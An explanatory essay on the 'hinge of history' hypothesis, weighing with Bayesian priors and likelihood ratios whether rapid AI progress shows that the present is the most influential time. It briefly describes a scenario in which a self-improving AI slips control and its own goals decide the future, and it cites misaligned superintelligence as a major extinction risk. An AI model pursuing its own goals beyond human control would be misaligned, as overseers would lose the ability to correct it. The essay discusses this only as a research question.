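# Imminent transformative AI as evidence that we live at a pivotal time

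## What is the hinge hypothesis, and how does evidence bear on it?

The hinge hypothesis is the claim that the most influential time there will ever be, called the hinge, is now. The hinge might instead lie in the past or centuries ahead, or perhaps no single time stands out enough to deserve the name. For anyone who wants to improve the distant future, whether the hypothesis is true affects the choice between acting now and saving resources for later.

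People most often cite rapid progress in artificial intelligence as evidence that the hinge is now. If machines will soon do most human work, including research, the next few decades may determine how the rest of history goes, and people alive at the time may be able to influence it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely such progress would be if the hinge were now, compared with how likely it would be if the hinge came later, had already passed or did not exist.

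### Parfit's remark and MacAskill's two versions

The name comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." His reason was the speed of change. Science and technology had transformed the world in two centuries and would give humans still greater powers. If humans acted wisely for a few more centuries, they would survive their most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. Parfit had already written in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In a 2015 talk in Oxford, he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, since humans could either found a galaxy-wide civilisation or end the chance of one. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher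 William MacAskill (2020) observes that Parfit asserts the claim in his written work without arguing for it.

MacAskill has twice restated the remark precisely enough to assign it a probability. His 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, treats it as a claim about times, usually centuries. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living in the first than to one living in the second, provided the resources go to direct work and are not invested. (A longtermist thinks that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most.) His later paper, which became a book chapter in 2022, treats it as the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. MacAskill suggests that "among the very most influential" could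 mean, for example, in the top million.

Both versions rest on the idea of leverage, which MacAskill calls "influentialness". Leverage is how much expected good one extra unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. It concerns what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and had the chance to talk him out of politics, would have had a great deal of leverage even if they let the chance go. Leverage also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer whose choices could have shaped the whole human future, but who had no way of knowing it, had very little. So an era in which much happens that matters for the long run need not be an era of high leverage.

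MacAskill restricts the hypothesis to direct spending because he wants to inform the choice between spending now and investing to spend later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If civilisation may last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries matters very little, so patient altruists have a strong reason to wait unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good. That decision requires only a weaker claim, which MacAskill also states, that people now have more leverage than almost anyone who will live in the next thousand years or so. This is the period over which one can hope to pass resources on.

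Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's 2022 wording departs from Parfit's idea of a hinge as a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes a vast future population, so anyone who knew it to be true would also know that humanity has a very long time left, and would have no reason to hurry about preventing extinction. Mogensen proposes requiring only that the *expected* future population be astronomical, which makes an enormous difference to the numbers, as shown below.

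### Two views on which the hypothesis would be true

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that would motivate the hypothesis. One centres on lock-in, in which some values or institutions control the future for a very long time and are almost impossible to dislodge. On this view, humanity is approaching a technology that will let the agents alive at the time make their values permanent. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, think this technology is AI more intelligent than humans. As MacAskill describes their view, an AI system becomes able to improve its own intelligence, each improvement helps with the next, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses the rest of humanity combined. The goals of whoever controls the system, or its own goals if nobody does, then determine what happens to the accessible universe. MacAskill's 2019 post credits the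 researcher Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the decisive moment comes when people learn to engineer the motivations of the next generation, through AI or possibly through genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

The other worldview is that we live in a time of perils, a limited period of unusually high extinction risk, after which the risk falls to a very low level. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). On this view, the period began with nuclear weapons, and synthetic biology will make it worse by enabling people to create pathogens that could kill everyone. It ends within a few centuries, when humanity becomes wise enough to manage its technology or has spread to other planets. The case for the hinge hypothesis is weaker if the risk will be higher still in some later century, because that century would be a better candidate for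 the hinge. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. And if nobody can reduce the risk, it doesn't give anyone more influence over the future.

AI is also part of this second picture. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a total existential risk of about one in six this century, meaning the risk of extinction or another permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. According to MacAskill, almost two-thirds of that comes from misaligned superintelligence, which is AI that is far more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with theirs.

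### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The prior is the probability of a claim before one takes the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with a 7/12 chance of winning has odds of 7 to 5. In this form the rule reads:

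posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses mammogram results as a teaching example. One woman in a hundred has breast cancer, and the test comes out positive for 90% of women who have it and 9% of women who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 90/9, or 10. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A woman who tests positive therefore probably does not have cancer, even though the test is quite good. Counting the women gives the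 same answer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who do not have it, about 89 test positive, so about 9 of the 98 positive results are correct.

A footnote in MacAskill's chapter wrongly defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That quantity is the posterior odds. In the mammogram example, the posterior odds are 10/99, or about 0.1, and anyone who took 0.1 for the likelihood ratio would conclude that a positive mammogram is evidence *against* cancer. The error doesn't affect MacAskill's argument, because his calculations use the right quantity. He also sets up the Bayes factor correctly in his 2019 post, where he arrives at a ratio of at most 100 for the hinge hypothesis.

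Much of the difficulty lies in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the false alarm rate, which is how often evidence of a given kind appears when the hypothesis it supports is false. If people living at the hinge were certain to see striking progress in AI, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by the false alarm rate, and further detail about how well the evidence fits a present hinge could not raise it. A false alarm rate of 1% caps the ratio at 100, and a rate of 20% caps it at 5.

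"The hinge is not now" also covers several different possibilities, so the false alarm rate is an average over them, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence is certain if the hinge is now, has a 50% chance of appearing now if the hinge is two centuries away, and has a 1% chance on every other possibility. If a hinge two centuries away accounts for a tenth of the probability that the hinge is not now, the false alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9%, and the likelihood ratio is about 17. Without that alternative, the ratio would be 100. There may be other alternatives that nobody has thought of, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, one can almost never calculate how probable the evidence would be on such hypotheses.

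Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. In that case, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two conditionally independent positive results, each as strong as the mammogram, would have a joint ratio of 100 and raise the probability of cancer to about 50%. A second doctor's reading of the same image adds much less evidence, because a harmless shadow that misled the first doctor would probably mislead the second.

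### The published priors

The prior is set independently of the evidence about AI, and writers on the hinge have proposed values that differ by more than sixteen orders of magnitude. MacAskill starts from the principle that one should reason as if one were a random pick from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion if a trillion trillion people are to come, and one in 100 million if a hundred trillion are. To get a prior for centuries rather than people, MacAskill's 2019 post multiplies a trillion years by a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, which gives an expected million centuries, and spreads the probability of being the most influential evenly over the first tenth of them. MacAskill later corrected the post, restating the prior as 1/n on the assumption that civilisation lasts n centuries.

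In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky starts from the guess that humanity will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation some time in the next 1,000 centuries, or that it has a 10% chance of doing so in the next 100 centuries. Either guess implies about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the launch happens in any given century of that period.

In his reply to the 2019 post, Ord rejected the even spread, arguing that the probability of extinction or lock-in should fall over time because an early occurrence rules out later ones. If an event has not happened in n periods and its underlying rate is unknown, Laplace's rule of succession gives it roughly a 1 in n chance of happening in the next period, and a variant that Ord prefers gives half that. Over the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, the two rules give 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000 for the next century. But Ord thinks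 that time should be measured in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the figures become 1 in 20 and 1 in 40.

The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, calculated with Bayes' rule, that would raise each prior to a posterior of 1 in 10.

| Source | Prior | Claim | Ratio needed for 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 1 in a million trillion | We are among the million most influential people, with a trillion trillion to come | about 100,000 trillion |
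| MacAskill | 1 in 100 million | The same, with a hundred trillion to come | about 11 million |
| MacAskill's 2019 post | 1 in 100,000 | This is the most influential century | about 11,000 |
| Karnofsky | about 1 in 1,000 | This century launches a stable galaxy-wide civilisation | about 110 |
| Ord | 1 in 20 to 1 in 40 | A first decisive event, such as extinction or lock-in, comes in the next century | 2 to 4 |

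These priors are for different claims. MacAskill's two smallest priors are about people, the figure of 1 in 100,000 is about a century's rank among all centuries, and Ord's range is about whether a certain kind of event happens for the first time. If a century contained the decisive event but nobody alive in it had any power over the outcome, Ord's claim would be true and MacAskill's false. Because the claims differ, a likelihood ratio calculated for one row cannot be applied to the prior in another. Strong evidence that lock-in will come this century bears directly on Ord's claim, but it bears on MacAskill's only to the extent that people can affect what gets locked in.

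Wording alone can change a prior greatly. Under Mogensen's repair, if N is the number of future people in millions, the random-pick principle gives a chance of 1/N for each possible value of N, and the prior is the average of these chances, weighted by probability. Small values of N dominate that average. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

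### From AI progress to leverage

The argument from AI to a present hinge has several links:

AI progress → transformative AI soon → lock-in or catastrophe → leverage for people now

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating research. AI timelines are probability forecasts of when transformative AI, or a milestone near it, will arrive. They cover only one step in the chain, from observed progress to transformative AI.

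In 2021, Karnofsky estimated probabilities for most of this argument. He gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives a probability of at least 1 in 6. His estimates don't include a probability for leverage. On that point, the introduction to his series, *The Most Important Century*, says that the transition could go many different ways and that "we have a chance to affect that".

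Overwhelming evidence that transformative AI is near can be only weak evidence for the hinge hypothesis. Suppose that AI progress bears on the hypothesis only by showing that transformative AI is near. Then the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis cannot exceed the probability that transformative AI is near if the hinge is now, divided by the probability that it is near if the hinge is not now. With invented figures of 90% and 30%, the ceiling is 3. Benchmark results that were a thousand times likelier with transformative AI near than with it far off would only roughly triple the odds that the hinge is now, because transformative AI could well be near even if the hinge is not now.

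AI progress supports the step to leverage less than it supports the other steps in the argument. MacAskill's 2019 post separates how pivotal a moment is from how much anyone can do about it. Someone could accept that this is a transformative moment and still think that people today are so bad at predicting the consequences of their actions, or so unsure what is worth wanting, that their money would do more good if better-informed successors spent it, even at a less pivotal time.

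## How strong did MacAskill judge the evidence to be?

MacAskill estimates the strength of the evidence for the hinge hypothesis in two ways. He first compares it to the evidence from a clinical trial, which suggests a likelihood ratio of around 3. He then works out a false alarm rate from history, which gives a ratio of at most 100. Both ratios are much too small to overcome his priors. They cover the whole case for the hypothesis, including the arguments about lock-in and the time of perils, and he doesn't estimate separately how much AI progress contributes.

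### The comparison with a clinical trial

A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. Researchers usually report the result with a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the treatment did nothing. Many fields accept a p-value of 0.05 or less as a positive result. According to King's College London (2018), a p-value of 0.05 corresponds under reasonable assumptions to a likelihood ratio of between 2.5 and 3.4 in favour of the treatment, which is weak evidence. The ratio is lower than the 20 to 1 that p = 0.05 might suggest because it also depends on how often a treatment that works would produce such a borderline result, which isn't very often.

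MacAskill rounds this to 3. At the other end of the scale, he notes that statisticians following Harold Jeffreys call a ratio of 100 "decisive". Yet moving from a prior of 1 in 100 million to a posterior of 1 in 10 takes a ratio of more than 10 million. It would take fifteen independent trials with a ratio of 3 each to reach that.

MacAskill finds it hard to see why the arguments that we live at a pivotal time should carry much more weight than one well-run trial with p = 0.05, let alone three million times as much. The arguments mostly concern future events, so they don't rest on data. In general they don't extrapolate trends or apply well-understood physical mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined them in depth when he wrote. Better measurements of AI progress could show that transformative AI is near, but the claims that it will lock in the future and that people now can affect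 the result would still rest on informal argument.

The comparison with trials is only a benchmark and doesn't limit how strong other evidence can be. Ordinary observation often has an enormous likelihood ratio. In one of MacAskill's own examples, someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up. You can be confident of the order you see, even though its prior probability was about 1 in 10^68, because you would almost never see that particular order by mistake. A ratio of 10 million is therefore not absurd, but it requires that mistakes hardly ever lead to the same conclusion, and MacAskill doubts that this is true of the claim that we live at the hinge of history.

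### One pivotal-seeming century in a hundred

The more direct estimate comes from *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. If people living at the most influential time would certainly see apparent evidence of it, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1. For the denominator, MacAskill asks how often people in other centuries have had evidence that seemed equally strong, and supposes that this happened in just one century of the past 10,000 years. That makes the denominator 0.01 and the ratio 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of about 1 in 1,000.

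MacAskill calls 0.01 conservative, but his examples suggest that it is too low. He lists the times of Moses, Buddha, Christ and Mohammed, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. He adds that people have forgotten countless other events that seemed momentous at the time. If Moses lived in the thirteenth century BC and Buddha in the fifth, the listed examples fall in at least seven different centuries, even if the colonial period adds none. Seven centuries in a hundred give a false alarm rate of 7% and a ratio of 1/0.07, or about 14. The prior of 1 in 100,000 then rises only to about 1 in 7,000.

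Even 7% may be too low, because people left no writing in most of those hundred centuries, so nobody knows what they thought. If we count only the 33 or so centuries since Moses, seven centuries is about 21%, and the ratio falls to about 5.

Some of these eras may not have been false alarms. MacAskill also lists the colonial period and the Second World War among times that might really have been particularly influential, along with the Axial age, when several major religions took shape. But only one century can be the most influential ever. Removing that century from the count leaves six false alarms in 99 centuries and raises the ratio from 14 to about 17.

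MacAskill says only that these events might have seemed like good evidence to observers at the time "had they thought about it", not that they believed they were living at a turning point. In the comments on the 2019 post, one reader suggested that before about 1500 most people saw history as stagnant or cyclical. Another replied that religious movements expecting an imminent transformation of the world have been fairly common, but that the idea of accelerating progress is recent. A third brought up Lucretius and Newton, who each noticed a burst of invention around them and explained it away. Lucretius thought the world was young and the arts were still developing. According to this reader, Newton thought comets regularly wiped out intelligent species, so humans had a short past and were still catching up.

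MacAskill answered that such cases show people failing to notice an important era, which is no reason to raise the posterior. He is right, because if people at the hinge had only a 50% chance of recognising the signs, the numerator would fall to 0.5 and the ratio would halve. But the first reader's point also affects the denominator. If the evidence is that well-informed people believe they live at the hinge, and such people seldom believed this in the past, then the false alarm rate is lower than the list of momentous events suggests.

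### Describing the evidence more narrowly

Nobody in those seven centuries had the kind of evidence that people now cite about AI. A follower of Mohammed in 630 had good reason to think that the world was changing, but had no machines that did intellectual work and no measurements of how fast they were improving. So the false alarm rate depends on how we describe the evidence. If the evidence is that something momentous seems to be happening, all seven centuries count. If it is that a new technology is rapidly taking over work that only people could do, perhaps only the century in which the industrial revolution began counts, which brings the rate back to 1%. If it is that machines are starting to take over research, no earlier century counts.

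The false alarm rate can be above zero even when the count is zero. By Laplace's rule of succession, something that has not happened in a hundred centuries still has about a 1 in 100 chance of happening in the next one. So however narrowly we describe the evidence, a record of a hundred centuries cannot by itself support a ratio much above 100. To justify a higher ratio, we would need some further reason to think that a civilisation would rarely develop this kind of AI except at its hinge.

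A narrower description can also reduce the numerator, because the hinge could be now for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. An engineered pandemic might threaten extinction, or a world war might leave one culture in control of the planet. Suppose people would see striking AI progress in only half of the cases where the hinge is now. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.5/0.01, or 50. If they would see it in only a tenth of those cases, the ratio is 10, which is lower than the 14 from the broad description.

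Adding detail therefore strengthens the evidence only if the detail is likelier when the hinge is now:

ratio with the detail = ratio without it × P(detail, if the hinge is now) / P(detail, if it is not)

Both probabilities on the right are conditional on the rest of the evidence. No earlier century had chatbots with today's brand names, but those names are just as likely whether or not the hinge is now, so they multiply the ratio by 1. The speed and generality of AI progress might multiply it by more than 1, if a hinge requires fast, general AI. Evidence about AI has also produced false alarms before, when researchers wrongly expected human-level machines.

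The table shows how MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 changes under each description. The first row is his own estimate, and the one-half figure in the last row is only an illustration.

| Description of the evidence | Probability if the hinge is now | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 1 in 100,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seems pivotal, as one century in 100 did | 1 | 1% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
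| Seems pivotal, as seven centuries in 100 did | 1 | 7% | 14 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Seems pivotal, as seven of the 33 centuries since Moses did | 1 | 21% | 5 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Machines are starting to take over research | 0.5 | 1% | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

### A conclusion that invites suspicion

MacAskill also thinks that the claim to be living at the hinge is "fishy", which he distinguishes from being merely improbable. If a dealer turns over a supposedly shuffled pack and the cards are in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Any other order is just as improbable, but only the perfect one has a plausible alternative explanation. Similarly, bad reasoning could easily lead people to conclude that their own century is the most important ever, but is much less likely to lead them to conclude that it is the 1,047th most important.

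Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that our reasoning about such questions is unreliable, and that unreliable reasoning would lead us to conclude that we live at the hinge one time in ten. We would then reach that conclusion by mistake 1% of the time. If the chance of really living at the hinge is 1 in 100,000, mistaken conclusions would outnumber correct ones by about 1,000 to 1.

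MacAskill names three sources of error. The first is salience, since we can see the importance of events around us more easily than that of future events involving technologies nobody has invented. His example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer its rivals with the words "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." It is an imperfect example, because Li Si seems to have been right that a great deal was at stake, even if the moment was not unique. Qin unified China in 221 BC, and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912.

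Confirmation bias is another source. People who want the world to do more about extinction risk, as MacAskill does, benefit when others believe the risk is high, so they may overstate it without realising. The last source is people's poor track record of judging how important historical events are. In the 2019 post, MacAskill adds that people have often overestimated the dangers of new technologies, such as trains, bicycles, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He admits that these are anecdotes and would like someone to study how often people overreact and underreact to new technology.

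These biases give more reason to doubt the later steps of the argument from AI than the first. Salience can easily make people overestimate how long AI's consequences will last or how much they can do about them, but it can hardly make them think a machine has proved a theorem when it hasn't.

A low likelihood ratio already accounts for the suspicion, because the false alarm rate includes the chance that faulty reasoning makes an ordinary century look like the hinge. Someone who sets that rate at 0.01 and then discounts the result because it is fishy counts the same errors twice. MacAskill avoids this by presenting the direct estimate as an alternative way to reach the same conclusion.

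### Lewis's objection and MacAskill's reply

Mogensen disputes the prior and the definition of influence, but not the likelihood ratio. Gregory Lewis, who does a lot of forecasting, challenged the ratio in an online exchange with MacAskill about the later paper's argument. If the prior is 1 in 100 million and the likelihood ratio is below 100, the posterior is below about 1 in a million. Yet in a footnote to the 2019 post, MacAskill had given a posterior of 0.1% to 1%, while calling the range "very made-up and very unstable". Lewis asked which figure he believed, and MacAskill chose 0.1%.

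Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, a thousand times the level that counts as decisive. Lewis pointed out that, in terms of odds, the gap between 1 in a million and 0.1% is as large as the gap between 1% and 91%. A posterior of 1 in a million would also be awkward, because it would let us all but rule out, without studying AI, the views on which superintelligent AI arrives soon and decides everything.

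Part of the gap arises because the two priors are for different claims. The footnote was about whether this is the most influential century, for which MacAskill's prior was 1 in 100,000. The prior of 1 in 100 million is for being among the million most influential people. Moving from 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of 0.1% to 1% requires a ratio of about 100 to 1,000. MacAskill's direct estimate was at most 100, which is the bottom of that range.

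MacAskill replied that other features of our time make up the difference. Humanity is early in its history, it lives on a single planet, and its economy is growing unusually fast. On one planet, a given sum of money is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in an interstellar civilisation, and almost anyone can communicate with almost anyone else instantly. MacAskill considers growth the strongest argument. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast must be brief. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, he argues, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the same 10,000-year period as our own time. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that 10% gives our century a 0.1% chance,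 the same figure he gave Lewis.

The reply explains that undisputed facts, such as our living on one planet, can have such large likelihood ratios because they exclude nearly all future centuries. Suppose that only 100 centuries out of a million have some feature, and that the hinge must be one of them. Learning that our century has the feature raises its probability of being the hinge from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, a factor of 10,000. But we cannot tell from the feature which of the 100 centuries is the hinge. MacAskill concedes that growth likewise gives no grounds for picking the present over some other century in the next few millennia.

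Lewis still had two complaints about method. First, if informal considerations such as growth and living on one planet can together supply a ratio of 100,000, it is unclear why the informal arguments about AI must stay below 100. Second, few people can reliably judge ratios above 100 unless they come from direct observation. If MacAskill's posterior odds could be wrong by up to a factor of 100,000 in either direction, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely, there would be more than a 20% chance that the hinge hypothesis deserves better than even odds.

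Lewis also accused MacAskill of a bait and switch. People who argue that AI makes this the hinge of history already know that humanity lives on one planet and that its economy is growing fast. Lewis argued that MacAskill left those facts out of the prior when he demanded a ratio of 10 million, which made the case from AI look hopeless. MacAskill thought the charge was not entirely fair, but he made some small changes to the paper in response.

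The charge has force, because MacAskill attributes his range of 0.1% to 1% to these general features of our time. To raise the probability to 10%, the AI evidence would need a likelihood ratio of only about 11 starting from 1%, or about 111 starting from 0.1%. The ratio of 14 from the seven pivotal-seeming centuries would raise 1% to about 13%, but 0.1% only to about 1.4%. These figures are too high if AI progress is partly the same evidence as fast growth, since the two likelihood ratios then cannot simply be multiplied.

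## Is living when AI is invented evidence in itself?

If humanity has a long future, almost everyone who ever lives will be born after the invention of AI. We seem to be among the tiny fraction of people alive to see it. This coincidence would be just as great whether or not the invention of AI is the hinge, so it is not in itself evidence that we live at the hinge.

Suppose that 10^100 people will ever live, and that about 10^10 of them are alive when AI is invented. Someone picked at random has a 1 in 10^90 chance of being one of them. That chance is the same whether the most influential time is the invention of AI or a war a million years later, so living when AI is invented is not evidence for either view over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1). But we do learn from it where in history we are. Before learning that, we should think our own time is almost certainly not the most influential,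 because almost no time is. Afterwards, the probability that we live at the most influential time is the probability that the invention of AI is the most influential time, which could be large or small.

In the online debate about MacAskill's argument, one commenter compared this to a lottery. Alice has found seven of the winning numbers on her ticket when her phone dies before she can check the rest, and she wonders whether giving the prize to charity would do much good. She would be wrong to reason that the case for the charity must be weak because it is astronomically unlikely that she would both win the lottery and do great good with the money. Her odds of winning don't affect how good the charity is.

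### How the astronomical numbers cancel

MacAskill wanted to start from a uniform prior and treat our early date as evidence, while others preferred a prior that already favoured early people. A commenter named Lukas argued in reply to MacAskill that the two methods must give the same answer if we do them properly, and MacAskill agreed.

Lukas assumed 10^100 people in all and asked about two groups, the 10^10 most influential people and the 10^11 earliest. A random person has a 1 in 10^90 chance of being in the influential group and a 1 in 10^89 chance of being in the early group. Bayes' rule then gives:

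P(influential, if early) = P(early, if influential) × 10^-90 / 10^-89 = P(early, if influential) / 10

Counting people gives the same result. If half of the ten billion most influential people are early, then five billion of the 100 billion early people are among the most influential, or 5%. The total population makes no difference. With 10^15 people instead of 10^100, the chance of being among the most influential would be 1 in 100,000 and the chance of being early would be 1 in 10,000, so we would still divide one half by 10.

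The same calculation works for the roughly 10^10 people alive at the invention of AI. This group is the same size as the influential group, so there is nothing left to divide by:

P(influential, if alive when AI is invented) = P(alive when AI is invented, if influential)

If 5% of the most influential people live at that time, then 5% of the people living at that time are among the most influential. Our odds of being among them start at about 1 to 10^90 and end at 1 to 19, so the likelihood ratio is about 5 × 10^88. Like the large ratio for living on a single planet, this ratio comes almost entirely from ruling out the people who live at other times, so it has almost nothing to do with AI.

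The answer depends on how many people we count as influential. Even if all of MacAskill's million most influential people were alive at the invention of AI, they would be one in 10,000 of the people alive then. If we know only that they are among the first 100 billion people, each of those 100 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. Mogensen calculates the same figure as the ceiling for a comparison with everyone who has lived so far. The chances are low partly because influence varies so much within a generation. MacAskill's example is a farmer in the Central African Republic, who may live at the most influential time ever but have no access to the opportunities that make it so. A rich, educated person who works on AI policy has further evidence about their own position.

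Lukas didn't think the remaining probability was easy to estimate. Guessing how many of the most influential people live early is not obviously easier than guessing how many early people are influential. MacAskill still found this framing helpful, because it shows that we need some reason to expect influential people to live early.

### The 2019 estimate mixes two ranges of centuries

The same question affects MacAskill's estimate of a likelihood ratio of at most 100. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the prior covers the first tenth of an expected million centuries, but the false alarm rate of 0.01 is based on only the past hundred. The rate should cover the same centuries as the prior, and more than 99.8% of those are still to come.

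Later centuries may rarely offer evidence like ours, because AI can be invented only once. The 2019 post lists other events that could make a future century look pivotal, such as the founding of a world government or the first settlement of other solar systems, but these too might account for only a few centuries out of 100,000. Suppose there has been one false alarm so far and no later century produces another. The false alarm rate is then about 1 in 100,000, so the likelihood ratio is about 100,000, which raises the prior of 1 in 100,000 to 50%. Counting gives the same result, since only two centuries offer the evidence and one of them is the hinge. With seven past false alarms and no later ones, the posterior is 1 in 8. With one past false alarm and ten later ones, it is 1 in 12.

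These figures don't account for our knowledge that we live early. The single false alarm is certain to fall in the last hundred centuries, but if the hinge is equally likely to be any of the 100,000, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling among them. Once we take our date into account, the false alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be the explanation, which brings us back to MacAskill's posterior of about 1 in 1,000.

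His figure therefore still holds despite the mismatch if the hinge is no more likely to come early than late. The table shows how the figure changes if an early hinge is more likely. The early period in the table is the hundred centuries ending with ours, and the chance of an early hinge is spread evenly over them.

| Chance that the hinge is in the early period | Prior for our century | Posterior with one false alarm in 100 | Posterior with seven in 100 |
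|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (even spread over 100,000 centuries) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 33% | 7% |

The prior in the second row is 100 times the prior in the first, a factor as large as MacAskill allows for all the evidence that our time seems pivotal. Whether influence tends to come early in a civilisation's history therefore matters at least as much as how pivotal our time seems.

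### Is the surprising thing that we are early?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued against MacAskill that most of the coincidence lies in our living so early, rather than in our living at the most influential time. If about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, then living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who demands astronomically strong evidence that we are influential should therefore demand nearly as much evidence that we are early. Yet hardly anyone doubts that, if humanity has a long future, we are early in it, because we can see that people live on only one planet.

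Shlegeris also thought we would expect early times to be influential even if we didn't know we lived in one. When there were very few humans, a volcanic eruption might have killed them all. Once civilisation has spread to regions so far apart that they can never affect one another, no single disaster can end it. In between, people may invent the means to destroy themselves before they invent the means to make themselves safe. None of these reasons assumes that our own generation is special, so they are less open to the suspicion that we exaggerate the importance of our own time.

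Shlegeris concluded that if we still insist we are probably not exceptional, we should mostly doubt that we are early. Either few people will come after us, or we live in a simulation, or we are badly confused, perhaps because we are dreaming. None of these possibilities is a reason to think that people who do live early in a long history have little influence.

MacAskill accepted that living so early in history should greatly raise our estimate of the chance that we live at a pivotal time. But he found it striking that, for people who believe we do, our early date contributes much more to the case than the familiar arguments about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and what will happen then. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

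Shulman replied that this accounting is misleading. Bacteria have outnumbered humans on Earth by more than a trillion trillion to one, so by the same accounting, the fact that we are not bacteria accounts for even more of the evidence. Yet we can judge whether AI or engineered pathogens are dangerous without considering how many bacteria have lived. Shulman also compared two possible futures, one with twice as many people living around distant stars as the other. Those people would know that they lived in an interstellar civilisation. Doubling their number doesn't change how many people find themselves in our situation, so it shouldn't change what we expect to happen this century. Shulman thinks the case depends on object-level questions, such as whether AI will lock in the future and whether people now can affect how it does so.

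Shulman is right that the size of the future population cannot settle the question by itself, as Lukas's calculation also shows. But it can matter indirectly, because a larger future has more occasions when someone might gain even more influence than people have now. Each of these lowers the share of the most influential people who are alive when AI is invented. Shulman granted that later opportunities might be bigger, but thought this becomes rapidly less likely as civilisation ages and expands. That claim about how history works needs its own evidence.

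### How much does being early help?

Early people have more of the future ahead of them, but MacAskill points out that the first person who ever lives has only about twice as many people after her as the median person does. A large advantage therefore needs another source. Lock-in could provide one, because a decision that fixes the future leaves later people with little to decide. A small population could also provide one, because each person then controls a larger share of the world's resources.

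However, later people know more. MacAskill notes that a well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw could produce mice. They had no idea how long humanity might last, and their moral views would have led them to spend money on causes that most people now reject. MacAskill would rather they had passed the money on to us, and he expects our successors to feel the same about us. Mogensen doubts that a trend of rising influence is well established, because MacAskill mostly compares our own time with earlier ones and gives little evidence about whether influence was already rising before.

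MacAskill also objected that if being early were enough, hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers could have done even more good than we can. He asked whether an altruist could have done more good with a bag of oats then, or could do more with the money it would sell for today. One reader answered that 50 kilograms of oats is worth only about £6 today and was worth far more, relative to people's wealth, in the Middle Ages. The reader added that a medieval altruist would have had less competition, and might have been the first to write down the case for animal welfare. The reader thought it unclear whether earlier times were more or less influential.

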